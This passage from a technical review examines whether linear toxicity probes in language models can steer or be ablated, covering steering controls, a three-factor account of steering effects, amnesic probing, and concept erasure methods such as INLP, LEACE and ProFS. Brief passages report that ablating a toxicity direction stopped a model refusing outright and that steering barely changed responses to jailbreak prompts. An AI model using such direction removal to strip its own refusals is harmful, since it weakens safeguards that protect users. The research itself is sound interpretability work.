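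Another possible cause is that the teams subtracted w one step earlier than the derivation assumes. Both papers write the vector as x^(L−1), where L is the number of layers. If the layers are numbered from 0, the update rule in Lee and colleagues' paper makes x^(L−1) the input to the final layer, not its output. The README for Lee and colleagues' code names the intervention script but doesn't specify the position, so anyone reproducing the result should check the script.

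If w were subtracted before the final layer, that layer could respond to the change in a way that depended on the text. Its keys and values would also change, which would have some direct effect on later tokens. The penalty would still reach the unembedding through the residual stream, though, and the other 23 layers of GPT-2 medium would already have processed the current token. The test would therefore provide a little evidence about how the final layer uses w and none about how the earlier layers do.

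### Controls for a steering result

Random variation among prompts is unlikely to explain the drops in toxicity from subtracting w. Toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of an average over 1,199 prompts is at most about 0.014. The smallest drop, 0.103, is much larger than that. Differences between steering vectors, such as 0.245 against 0.268, are less certain.

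The more serious questions are whether w is responsible for the drop in more than a trivial sense, and whether the text became less toxic. The table lists four controls that would help answer them.

| Control | Dathathri and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random change of equal size | No | No | No |
| Comparison with a word list | For topics only | No | For neuron edits only |
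| Human ratings of toxicity | Yes | No | No |
| Fluency of the steered text | For topics and sentiment only | No | No |

Subtracting a random vector is a useful control because any large disturbance can garble the text, and garbled text may get a low toxicity score. But a random vector of the same length as αw is a fairly weak control. In GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with a swear word's unembedding row. If w has a similarity of 0.3, its penalty on that word is about ten times as large. The random vector would probably also do less damage to ordinary text. A stricter test would increase the random vector's length until subtracting it raised perplexity as much as subtracting αw does, and then compare the toxicity scores.

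The most informative comparison at the last layer is with a vector built from a word list. A researcher could average the unembedding rows of common swear words, subtract the average for some neutral words, and use the result in place of w. If it lowered toxicity as much as w at the same perplexity, the trained probe would have contributed nothing to the steering result. Yang and colleagues built such a vector from ten words, but used it to decide how to edit neurons, not to steer at the last layer.

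A simpler version skips the vector and changes the probabilities of listed words directly. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with this approach when steering towards topics such as science or religion. Their baseline multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11, which is the same as adding 2.4 to its logit. Human raters found 36 percent of the baseline's passages on topic, against 48 percent for PPLM, which also had the advantage of choosing the best of several samples. Dathathri and colleagues explain that the baseline doesn't make related words outside the list more likely. Subtracting w gives every word in the vocabulary its own fixed adjustment, so it also affects related words that nobody listed, but unlike PPLM it can't adapt the adjustments to the text.

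Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both measured perplexity and F1 on Wikipedia text, which doesn't show whether the replies to toxic prompts still make sense. Those replies need a separate fluency test, because a drop in toxicity could come partly from replies that become repetitive.

Perplexity would not settle this even if they measured it on the steered replies. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive or negative sentiment with PPLM alone, human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. But the perplexity a separate language model assigned to the same passages hardly changed, from 42.1 to 41.8. Repetitive text can be easy for a model to predict and still be useless to read. For example, GPT-2 wrote "experiment" over and over when they pushed it hard towards science. They do not report fluency ratings for the passages they steered away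 from toxicity.

### When the probe and the scorer learn from the same comments

Human ratings matter most for Yang and colleagues' results because their scorer, Detoxify, was trained on the same Jigsaw comments as their probes. Any swearing tends to be labelled toxic in that data, and both the probes and Detoxify can learn this pattern. If they do, subtracting w suppresses swear words and lowers the text's Detoxify score, whether or not the text is any less hostile.

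As an extreme case, suppose that out of 100 continuations, 30 are hostile and contain swearing, 20 are friendly and contain swearing, 20 are hostile without swearing, and 30 are neither hostile nor contain swearing. A scorer that responds only to swear words would label 50 as toxic. If steering replaced every swear word with a milder one and changed nothing else, the scorer's count would fall from 50 to 0, but a person counting hostile texts would find 50 both before and after.

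Detoxify is better than this imaginary scorer, and some of the reduction it measures is surely real, since many people object to swearing itself. But the probe and the scorer are likely to make the same mistakes. A scorer's mistakes normally add noise to a comparison between steered and unsteered text, but steering removes the features that cause these mistakes, so they can systematically favour the steered text, and a larger test set would not correct that.

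Holding out some comments from the probe's training wouldn't help either. The problem is the overlap in what the two classifiers learned from the labels, and held-out Jigsaw comments were labeled through the same process.

Lee and colleagues used Perspective, which avoids the direct overlap with Detoxify's training but is not fully independent of the probe. Jigsaw built Perspective, and it can also give very high scores to harmless sentences that contain swear words. A reduction that appears with both scorers is more convincing than one with Detoxify alone, but both scorers could still be wrong in the same way.

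Dathathri and colleagues had four volunteers label the passages, so the large drop in toxicity they found on adversarial triggers doesn't depend on an automatic scorer. In describing the labelling, they don't say whether the volunteers knew which passages came from the steered model, which could have influenced borderline judgements. Their result is also for PPLM, which changes the keys and values at every layer, so it can't replace human ratings of text produced by subtracting w at the last layer.

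## Steering at earlier layers and when it fails

Subtracting w after the last layer amounts to a nearly fixed penalty on certain words. Intervening at an earlier layer is a stronger test because the remaining layers process the altered vector before the model picks a token, and how the change affects their output depends on whether they use the direction.

### What the remaining layers contribute

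Suppose a researcher adds a small vector v to the residual stream partway through the model. The logits then change by approximately Jv, where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that gives the sensitivity of each token's logit to each number in the stream. Every later layer adds an update to the stream, so, leaving out the final normalisation,

J = U + UR,

where U is the unembedding matrix and R describes how the later layers' updates change when the stream changes. After the last layer there are no more updates, so R is zero and only the fixed penalties and bonuses in Uv remain. At an earlier layer, R depends on the text.

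The U term also applies when steering at earlier layers, because the residual stream carries v to the unembedding unless a later layer cancels it. A middle-layer intervention could therefore lower toxicity only by penalising the same words after every prompt. A researcher could isolate the later layers' contribution by subtracting αw after layer 12 of GPT-2 medium and adding it back after layer 24. This would cancel the direct penalty, so any remaining drop in toxicity would come from how the 12 layers in between responded to the change.

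Intervening at an earlier layer also changes the keys and values in later layers, so it can affect later tokens through attention, as PPLM does. But it can disrupt more of the computation, so random vectors are still needed as a control.

### Three factors that determine the effect

A vector that can be used to detect a concept well may have little effect when researchers add it to a model's activations. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors. They measure a concept by P, the total probability the model gives to a set of tokens associated with it. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other. The derivation has four steps.

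1. Adding v changes the logits by about Jv.
2. The softmax turns logit changes into probability changes. A token gains probability if its logit rises by more than the average, with each token weighted by its current probability.
3. Adding up the gains and losses of the concept's tokens gives the covariance between r and Jv, with the same weights.
4. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

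ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv).

The first factor, capacity, is large if the push changes the logits of likely tokens by very different amounts. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)) because r contains only zeros and ones. It peaks at 0.5 when the concept's tokens together have half the probability, and falls to 0.1 at 1 percent and 0.01 at 0.01 percent. The third, alignment, is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens and negative if it favours other tokens.

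The three-token example from the last-layer test illustrates the formula. With α at 3 instead of 30, subtracting w changes the swear word's logit by −0.18 and the two neutral words' logits by 0 and 0.03. Capacity is 0.096, responsiveness is 0.50 and alignment is −0.99. Their product is about −0.048, so the swear word's probability should fall by 4.8 points, from 51 to 46 percent. The exact calculation gives the same answer.

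Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is", to express the concept. It also wrote one neutral completion for each opening. A concept's tokens were those that appeared in its training set completions but in none of the neutral ones. There were only 243 neutral sentences to compare against, so this rule must also pick up many ordinary words.

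The paper gives expressions of trust and geographic locations as examples of the concepts and puts the full list in its code repository. It therefore doesn't establish whether toxicity was one of them, and its figures are evidence about steering in general.

The main experiment added each concept's difference of means while the models processed 16,000 web passages, and measured the actual change in P. It then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor.

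| Factor that is low | Change in the effect |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 84% smaller |
| Responsiveness | 95% smaller |
| Alignment | Can reverse, suppressing the concept |
| All three | Practically no effect |

The formula predicts this pattern for very small pushes, so the experiment mainly supports using it for real interventions.

#### Capacity

In a typical context, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or roughly 1 percent of the residual stream's dimensions. A random vector lies mostly outside these directions. Differences of means had 90 percent more capacity than random vectors and 26 percent more than probe weights of the same length. This is one reason to expect differences of means to steer better, but capacity measures only how much the output changes, not what it changes to.

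#### Responsiveness

As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability an intervention added went to tokens already in the top 2.5 percent of the vocabulary. The same was broadly true of random vectors, so this limit seems to come from the context. The limit is fairly loose, since 2.5 percent of Llama 3.1's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, which could easily include some swear words.

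The effect of steering on toxicity depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Toxic words are already likely on the RealToxicityPrompts challenge set, so steering can remove a lot of probability from them. If a researcher instead adds w after a neutral prompt and the output stays polite, the direction may still have a causal effect. Toxic words may have started with too little probability for moderate steering to raise it noticeably.

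#### Alignment

Shafran and Geva also calculated the best direction for promoting each concept in each context. For the same concept in two contexts, the best directions usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from another context kept at most 40 percent of its alignment, and less than 10 percent in early layers. A single vector used in every context therefore can't match the best direction for each one.

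Even within one prompt, the best place to intervene may be earlier than the last token. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a vector for "green" had an alignment of 0.14 at the final token and 0.88 at the word "green" seven tokens earlier. Adding the vector at the earlier word had 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of "green" as the answer as adding it at the final token, even though the final token had the higher capacity.

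#### Training probes to steer

These results suggest a way to improve a probe. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity and trained a new probe whose weights had to be a combination of them. They steered with the ordinary and the restricted probes and scored the text for fluency and how well it expressed the concept. The restricted probes raised the median score by 118 percent for Gemma, 57 percent for Qwen, 23 percent for Mistral and 17 percent for Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent.

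So an ordinary probe puts much of its weight on directions that help classify text but hardly affect the output. These could include the directions a filter uses to cancel noise. However, the restricted probes often steered only about as well as a difference of means, which takes much less compute because it needs no Jacobians.

### Accurate probes that do not steer

Perfect detection doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated these questions from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

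The perfect score is less impressive because the invented names were easy to spot. The norm of a name's input embedding alone was enough to classify 83 percent of the questions correctly. The difference of means promoted a mixture of tokens, and Galeone and colleagues suspect that it reflected how the questions were phrased.

Vectors built from the unembedding rows of words that typically open a refusal or a cautious answer worked better. Combining two such vectors raised the refusal rate from 40 to 73 percent on 30 questions with obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 percent on 30 subtler ones. The combination caused one wrong refusal in 55 questions about real things.

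In the same model, one vector both detected and controlled the output format. Gemma normally puts JSON inside a code block. The vector, which was the unembedding row for an opening brace minus the row for the code-block marker, separated JSON in a code block from bare JSON. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the code block every time, while none of 100 random vectors did.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that one direction can both read and steer. Layers 20 to 25 are the last six of Gemma's 26, and the vector came from the same tokens it had to promote and suppress, so the direct path to the unembedding could account for most of the effect. A difference of means computed from the two formats' activations was nearly orthogonal to the steering vector. Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine between separately built reading and steering vectors was near chance for both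 behaviours, so it did not predict which behaviour they could steer.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared several vectors for the same behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt that contradicted the user, for example by requiring JSON when the user wanted plain text. They used probes to predict which instruction the model would follow, and steered the model towards obeying the system prompt.

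| Vector | Share of coherent answers that follow the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance | 16% |
| Weights of a probe for one type of conflict (four probes, α = 5) | 11–26% |
| Average of those four probes' weights (α = 5) | 40% |
| Average of those four probes' weights (α = 7) | 53% |

The vector in the second row separated the two outcomes best but had almost no effect on the answers. It separates them so well because multiplying by the inverse covariance turns a difference of means into a filter. Averaging the four probes probably helped because it kept what they had in common and diluted what was specific to one type of conflict. Researchers could also average separate probes for insults, threats and the other Jigsaw labels.

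The experiment covered only four types of conflict, each in two versions, and the best vector had no effect on two of the eight combinations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also didn't steer with a plain difference of means. It was important that they counted only coherent answers, because with one vector 28 percent of all answers seemed to follow the system prompt, but 98 percent of all answers were repetition loops.

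### A probe direction that beats random ones

Adding a probe's weights can also steer a model. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), who are not the DAPI team, trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then added α times the probe's weights at every token, at layer 20 of Qwen2-7B's 28 layers. As α rose from −5 to 5, the error rate on 617 held-out questions fell steadily from 61 to 52 percent, a drop of 9.1 points. Random vectors changed it by 0.8 points, and vectors at right angles to the probe's weights changed it by 0.3.

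Five other models gave similar results, and across all six the change ranged from 2.8 to 10 points. The controls are good evidence that the learned direction itself affects the answers. The practical benefit is small, since Qwen's error rate without steering was 56 percent and more than half of the 9.1 points came from making the model worse.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested steering on a related task, using hallucination probes on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, at six strengths each. No hallucinated answer became correct. These interventions changed a single position at a single layer, whereas Cho, Wu and colleagues steered at every token, which could explain much of the difference. Correcting a particular answer is also harder than shifting an error rate, because the right answer may not be stored in the model. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection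 in Looped Language Models*, likewise found that probes could predict whether an answer would be correct, but that steering along directions from such probes did not improve the answers.

### How reliable steering is across many concepts

Single case studies can't show how often steering works. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The methods that learn from labelled data had at most 144 examples per concept. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

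For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Of the methods that learn a vector, including ordinary probes, only ReFT-r1 was competitive with these two. Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 themselves and trained its vector both to detect a concept and to make the model more likely to write text expressing it. For detection alone, the difference of means was among the best methods.

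Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to break activations down into many features, did poorly on both tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later got much better results from them on the same benchmark by using labelled data to choose and name the features. Steering then came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. A low score on *AxBench* may therefore reflect how researchers chose a vector as well as the type of vector.

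Steering can also backfire on individual prompts even when it works on average. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 behaviours, such as personality traits. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for answers that did and didn't show the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between individual pairs of answers pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector.

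This is compatible with the finding that the best-separating vector in Llama-3.1-8B hardly steered, because Braun compared different behaviours using the same kind of vector, while Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared different vectors for one behaviour. Good separation along a difference of means suggests that the behaviour has a fairly consistent representation, but a filter can separate the groups well just by cancelling noise.

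Braun's result is a reason to expect a single toxicity vector to work unevenly, because insults, obscenities and threats may each differ from ordinary comments in their own way.

### Toxicity directions in the middle layers

A search found no published test that adds or subtracts a Jigsaw probe's weights at a middle layer. Li and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on a related toxicity direction. They varied the amount of toxic text in a model's pretraining data and measured how easily the model could be steered.

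In theory, if a model has more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, so steering one feature also disturbs others. In a toy transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream and 12 features, a rare feature's direction overlapped strongly with its closest neighbour's, and the overlap fell as the feature became more common in the training data. Filtering toxic text out of a model's training data might therefore leave it with a toxicity direction that is hard to steer along without side effects.

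To test this, they trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, from 0 to 25 percent of the data. They trained each version twice, then trained a linear probe on the output of each of the model's 384 attention heads, using 8,960 ToxiGen texts with human toxicity labels. On average, the probes were about 1 percentage point more accurate for the model with 25 percent 4chan data than for the one with none (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The number of heads with highly accurate probes grew more noticeably.

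The steering experiments used inference-time intervention to shift the outputs of the top 30 heads along their toxicity directions, at three strengths. Perspective scored the model's continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The experiments also measured the model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, on ordinary web text.

| 4chan data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
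|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 10 percent 4chan data was more toxic than the other model, but at every steering strength it was less toxic. Medium and strong steering also raised its loss more, however, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar losses. In those comparisons, the 4chan model was clearly less toxic on both sets of prompts with weak steering. With heavier steering, it was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but had no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

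Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen, so the directions may work especially well on that dataset's prompts. RealToxicityPrompts is the better test of whether the toxicity direction itself became easier to steer, and the evidence from it is mixed.

It is also unclear whether the clearer representation caused the improvement. The model's ability to recognise toxic text when asked kept improving as the share of 4chan data grew, but steering worked best at 10 percent and less well beyond that. If better detection led directly to better steering, the two should have peaked together. The model trained with 10 percent 4chan data also responded much better to methods other than steering. A prompt asking for respectful text lowered its RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 24.8, but hardly changed the score of the model trained without 4chan data (31.2 to 31.0). After DPO, the model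 with 4chan data scored 13.0 and the one without it scored 29.7. The model may have learned more about what to avoid from exposure to toxic text, and the clearer linear direction may be only one result of that.

The choice of layer also matters in steering methods that don't use probe weights. In *CogSteer*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a copy of a model to be toxic, then steered the original away from it using the difference between the two models' attention values at one layer. Intervening at a selected layer reduced toxicity by 13.45 percentage points more than intervening at the last layer, but they chose that layer by trying several candidates, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) used a similar attention-based method across many layers. Leaving out the lowest layers weakened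 the detoxification only slightly, while layers 15 to 18 mattered most.

Steering with probe weights at middle layers has been less successful for the broader category of harmful content. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, probes on the residual stream had an average accuracy of about 89 percent. Stronger steering along the main direction the probes shared, at five layers between 9 and 15, did not consistently increase the share of safe responses to jailbreak prompts. That share peaked at about 92 percent, compared with 89 percent without steering.

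Subtracting a toxicity direction can make a model more toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) tested a difference-of-means vector at the final layer of Pythia-1B, before and after training that made the model less toxic. In the original model, adding more of the vector steadily raised toxicity. In the detoxified model, adding it had no effect, and subtracting it raised both toxicity measures to their maximum of 1.0.

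## Removing the direction to test whether the model relies on it

Steering can move an activation to a point it would never reach on ordinary text, so changing the output this way doesn't show that the model's ordinary outputs depend on the direction. Suppose that on ordinary text the activations' component along a direction always lies between −1 and 1, and that a later layer responds only when that component exceeds 10. Adding 20 units of the direction would change the output a great deal, even though the direction has no effect on what the model normally writes. Testing whether the model relies on the direction therefore requires removing it from the activations instead of adding more of it.

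### Ablating one direction

Ablation subtracts from each activation exactly the part that lies along the direction. If u is the direction scaled to length 1 (for a probe, w/‖w‖), then

x′ = x − (x·u)u,

and x′·u is zero for every text. Steering subtracts the same amount everywhere. Ablation subtracts a lot where the component is large, nothing where it is zero, and adds some of the direction where it is negative.

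Zero isn't always a neutral value. If the component ranges from 48 to 52 on ordinary text, setting it to zero is itself a very large push. A safer version sets it to its average, m:

x′ = x − (x·u − m)u.

The last layer is a poor place for this test, as it is for steering, because ablating any direction close to the unembedding rows of swear words will usually make those words less likely. Ablating at a middle layer is more informative, but later layers can add the component back. *From Directions to Cones* therefore ablates the direction at every token and twice in every layer, which prevents this but also cuts most of the component's direct path to the unembedding.

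### Removing everything a linear probe can find

Ablating a probe's weights can leave the label readable. In the two-number example, where x₁ = y + 3n and x₂ = n, the probe w = (1, −3) recovers the toxicity y perfectly. Ablating w leaves (0.9y + 3n, 0.3y + n). Both coordinates are multiples of 3y + 10n, which has a correlation of 3/√109, or about 0.29, with toxicity. A new probe would be right 62 percent of the time. Ablating the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves (0, n), which contains no information about toxicity.

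*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the removal to catch information left after the first round. INLP trains a linear classifier, removes the directions given by its weights from the representations, and trains a new classifier on what is left, until no linear classifier beats always guessing the majority class. The paper used INLP to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still predicted gender with 85 percent accuracy.

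Repeating the removal can also destroy unrelated information. In the two-number example, a second round would remove (3, 1), the only direction left, erasing the topic n along with the toxicity. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared those 35 rounds of INLP with ablating the difference of means once. The single ablation hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less, although INLP did better on one standard test of bias.

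*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that, for convex losses such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor can beat a constant one if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Convexity implies that a linear predictor's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, a constant predictor that always gives the output for that shared mean therefore does at least as well.

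The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − [(x − μ)·v / (d·v)]·d,

where μ is the average activation, d is the difference of means and v = Cov(x)⁻¹·d. The vector v is the least-squares filter. LEACE therefore uses the filter to measure how toxic an activation is, and the difference of means to take that amount away. The table applies each method to the two-number example.

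| Method | What is left | Best linear accuracy | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (y + 3n, n) | 100% | 0 |
| Ablating w | (0.9y + 3n, 0.3y + n) | 62% | 0.1 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 11 |
| Ablating the difference of means | (0, n) | 50% | 10 |
| LEACE | (3n, n) | 50% | 1 |

Only LEACE removes the toxicity and leaves the noise in both coordinates as it was.

Its guarantee does not extend to AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still separate two classes by that measure when their means are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 for non-toxic comments, and for toxic ones it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, yet the AUROC is 0.9. The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that after gender is removed from a set of biographies, a classifier might still recover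 it among the nurses. Likewise, erasing Jigsaw's toxic label could leave threats easy to tell from harmless comments, because threats contribute so little to the average for toxic comments.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which information a model relies on. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and six kinds of linguistic label, such as parts of speech and the boundaries of phrases. For each kind of label, they

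1. trained a linear probe on BERT's last-layer activations,
2. removed the label from those activations with INLP,
3. measured how often BERT still predicted the right word,
4. repeated the measurement after removing the same number of random directions, and
5. supplied the correct labels as an extra input, retrained the word-prediction step, and checked whether accuracy recovered.

The fourth step controls for general damage. The fifth checks whether the missing label is enough to account for the loss.

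| Label | Probe accuracy | Majority class | Directions removed | Word accuracy, label removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
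| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly because it could see the words it had to predict. Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did not reduce word accuracy. Probes were least accurate on grammatical relations, and removing those reduced word accuracy the most. Across the six labels, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Six labels are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to establish that a model can leave decodable information unused.

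A model that doesn't use a direction in one setting may still use it in another. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing the directions that encode phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing those for phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point.

The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing than the size of the drop suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Supplying the correct labels restored accuracy to only 73.8 percent.

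*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the six tests. With INLP, removing grammatical relations cut word accuracy to 8.7 percent, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 4.7 percent, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used the relations. Removing differences of means took only 41 projections and left accuracy at 79.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for random directions. With LEACE, the figures were 86.8 and 93.7 percent. These two results show that BERT did use the information, but the apparent drop in accuracy from removing it was 7 to 15 points, rather than the 85 points found with INLP.

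The choice between INLP and LEACE should matter for toxicity too, because the phrase-boundary labels have two classes, like Jigsaw's. INLP removed dozens of directions for each phrase-boundary label, while LEACE would remove at most one.

*LEACE* also applied the test to models that write text from left to right, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer. This raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 that a predictor would get from word frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that predictor, so the older method must have damaged other information. But the loss after LEACE erasure also exceeded the word-frequency baseline in three of the four Pythia models, so its results may also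 overstate how much a model relies on the erased label.

### When removal gives the wrong answer

Suppose a later layer in the two-number example reads only x₁. It uses toxicity, because x₁ = y + 3n. After a researcher ablates w, the layer receives 0.9y + 3n, almost the same value, so the output hardly changes. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores toxicity.

If the layer instead reads only x₂, it depends on the topic but not on toxicity. Ablating w changes its input from n to n + 0.3y, which introduces a dependence on toxicity. Kumar and colleagues prove that INLP can mix features in this way and caution against treating a drop in performance as evidence of reliance.

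Later layers of a language model can also recover information that a researcher removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information at any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Fel and colleagues used LEACE to erase the background at layer 9 of an image model. A new linear probe at that layer was close to chance, but a nonlinear one had an AUROC above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. The class means were equal, but the activations still varied in different ways for the two backgrounds, and later layers could turn that difference back into a linear one. Their model was still training, which makes this recovery more likely, so a language model with fixed weights might recover less.

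The difference of means that LEACE removes includes a component for swearing, which is correlated with toxicity. Even if the removal were perfect and the output became less toxic, the model might have been relying on a representation of swear words rather than of hostility.

We can interpret the result of removing the direction only if we know both how the model's output changed and whether new probes can still detect toxicity.

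| Can new probes find the label, here or in later layers? | Toxicity of the output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unchanged | Inconclusive, because the model may use what is left |
| Yes | Falls more than with control directions | The model relies on something along the direction, and may have other sources |
| No | Unchanged | The model probably doesn't rely on label information that a probe can find at this layer |
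| No | Falls more than with control directions | The model relies on the direction, which may represent toxicity or a correlate |
| Either | Falls about as much as with control directions | General damage could explain the fall |
| Either | Rises | The removal affected the output, but may have damaged the model or removed something that restrained it |

In the third case, the model might still use the label in a nonlinear form, so at least one of the new probes should be nonlinear. The fourth case comes closest to showing that the model relies on the direction, provided the text stays fluent.

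A more demanding control would remove a swearing direction, computed from friendly comments with and without swear words. If that lowered toxicity as much as removing the probe direction, it would be evidence that the model relies on swearing. Human raters could also count hostile replies that contain no swear words.

### Attempts to remove toxicity

Two published attempts to remove toxicity used directions from data other than the Jigsaw comments, so they are only indirect evidence about a Jigsaw probe.

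*From Directions to Cones* tried ablating two directions on ToxiGen. The first was the difference between the activations of a model that writes toxic text and one that doesn't, and ablating it made the output unintelligible. Two models can differ in many ways besides toxicity, so this direction may have included features needed to write any intelligible text. The second was the difference of means. When it was ablated, the model no longer refused outright but still didn't write toxic text. The paper gives no figures for either attempt and doesn't name the model.

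The procedure has worked on simple factual statements, where ablating a single truth direction flipped at least 98.6 percent of the answers in each of five models. The toxicity test, however, measured whether removing the direction would make a model *produce* toxic text, on the assumption that the model has to recognise toxicity in order to refuse. If removing it doesn't have that effect, the result is evidence about refusal, but doesn't establish whether a model that readily writes toxic text relies on such a direction to do so.

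*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) edits a model's weights instead of its activations. Its method, ProFS (earlier called DeTox), uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts that Lee and colleagues created for DPO. The non-toxic texts come from Wikipedia, and PPLM generated the toxic ones. If Lee and colleagues steered PPLM with a Jigsaw classifier, as Dathathri and colleagues did, Jigsaw's labels indirectly shaped these pairs.

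At each layer, ProFS subtracts the activation for the non-toxic text from the activation for the toxic one. It removes the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic activation, then finds the k directions that account for most of what is left. If P is the matrix that projects onto those directions and W holds a layer's value vectors, the edited weights are

W′ = (I − P)W.

The MLP layers that ProFS edits can no longer write anything along the k directions, but attention and any unedited MLP layers still can.

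Uppaal and colleagues' edit to GPT-2 medium, with 500 pairs and k = 2, lowered the average Detoxify score on the RealToxicityPrompts challenge set from 48.0 to 26.8 percent and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered the score only to 36.4 percent, but left perplexity almost unchanged at 29.9. The effect of the edit depended heavily on the choice of layers.

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
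|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |

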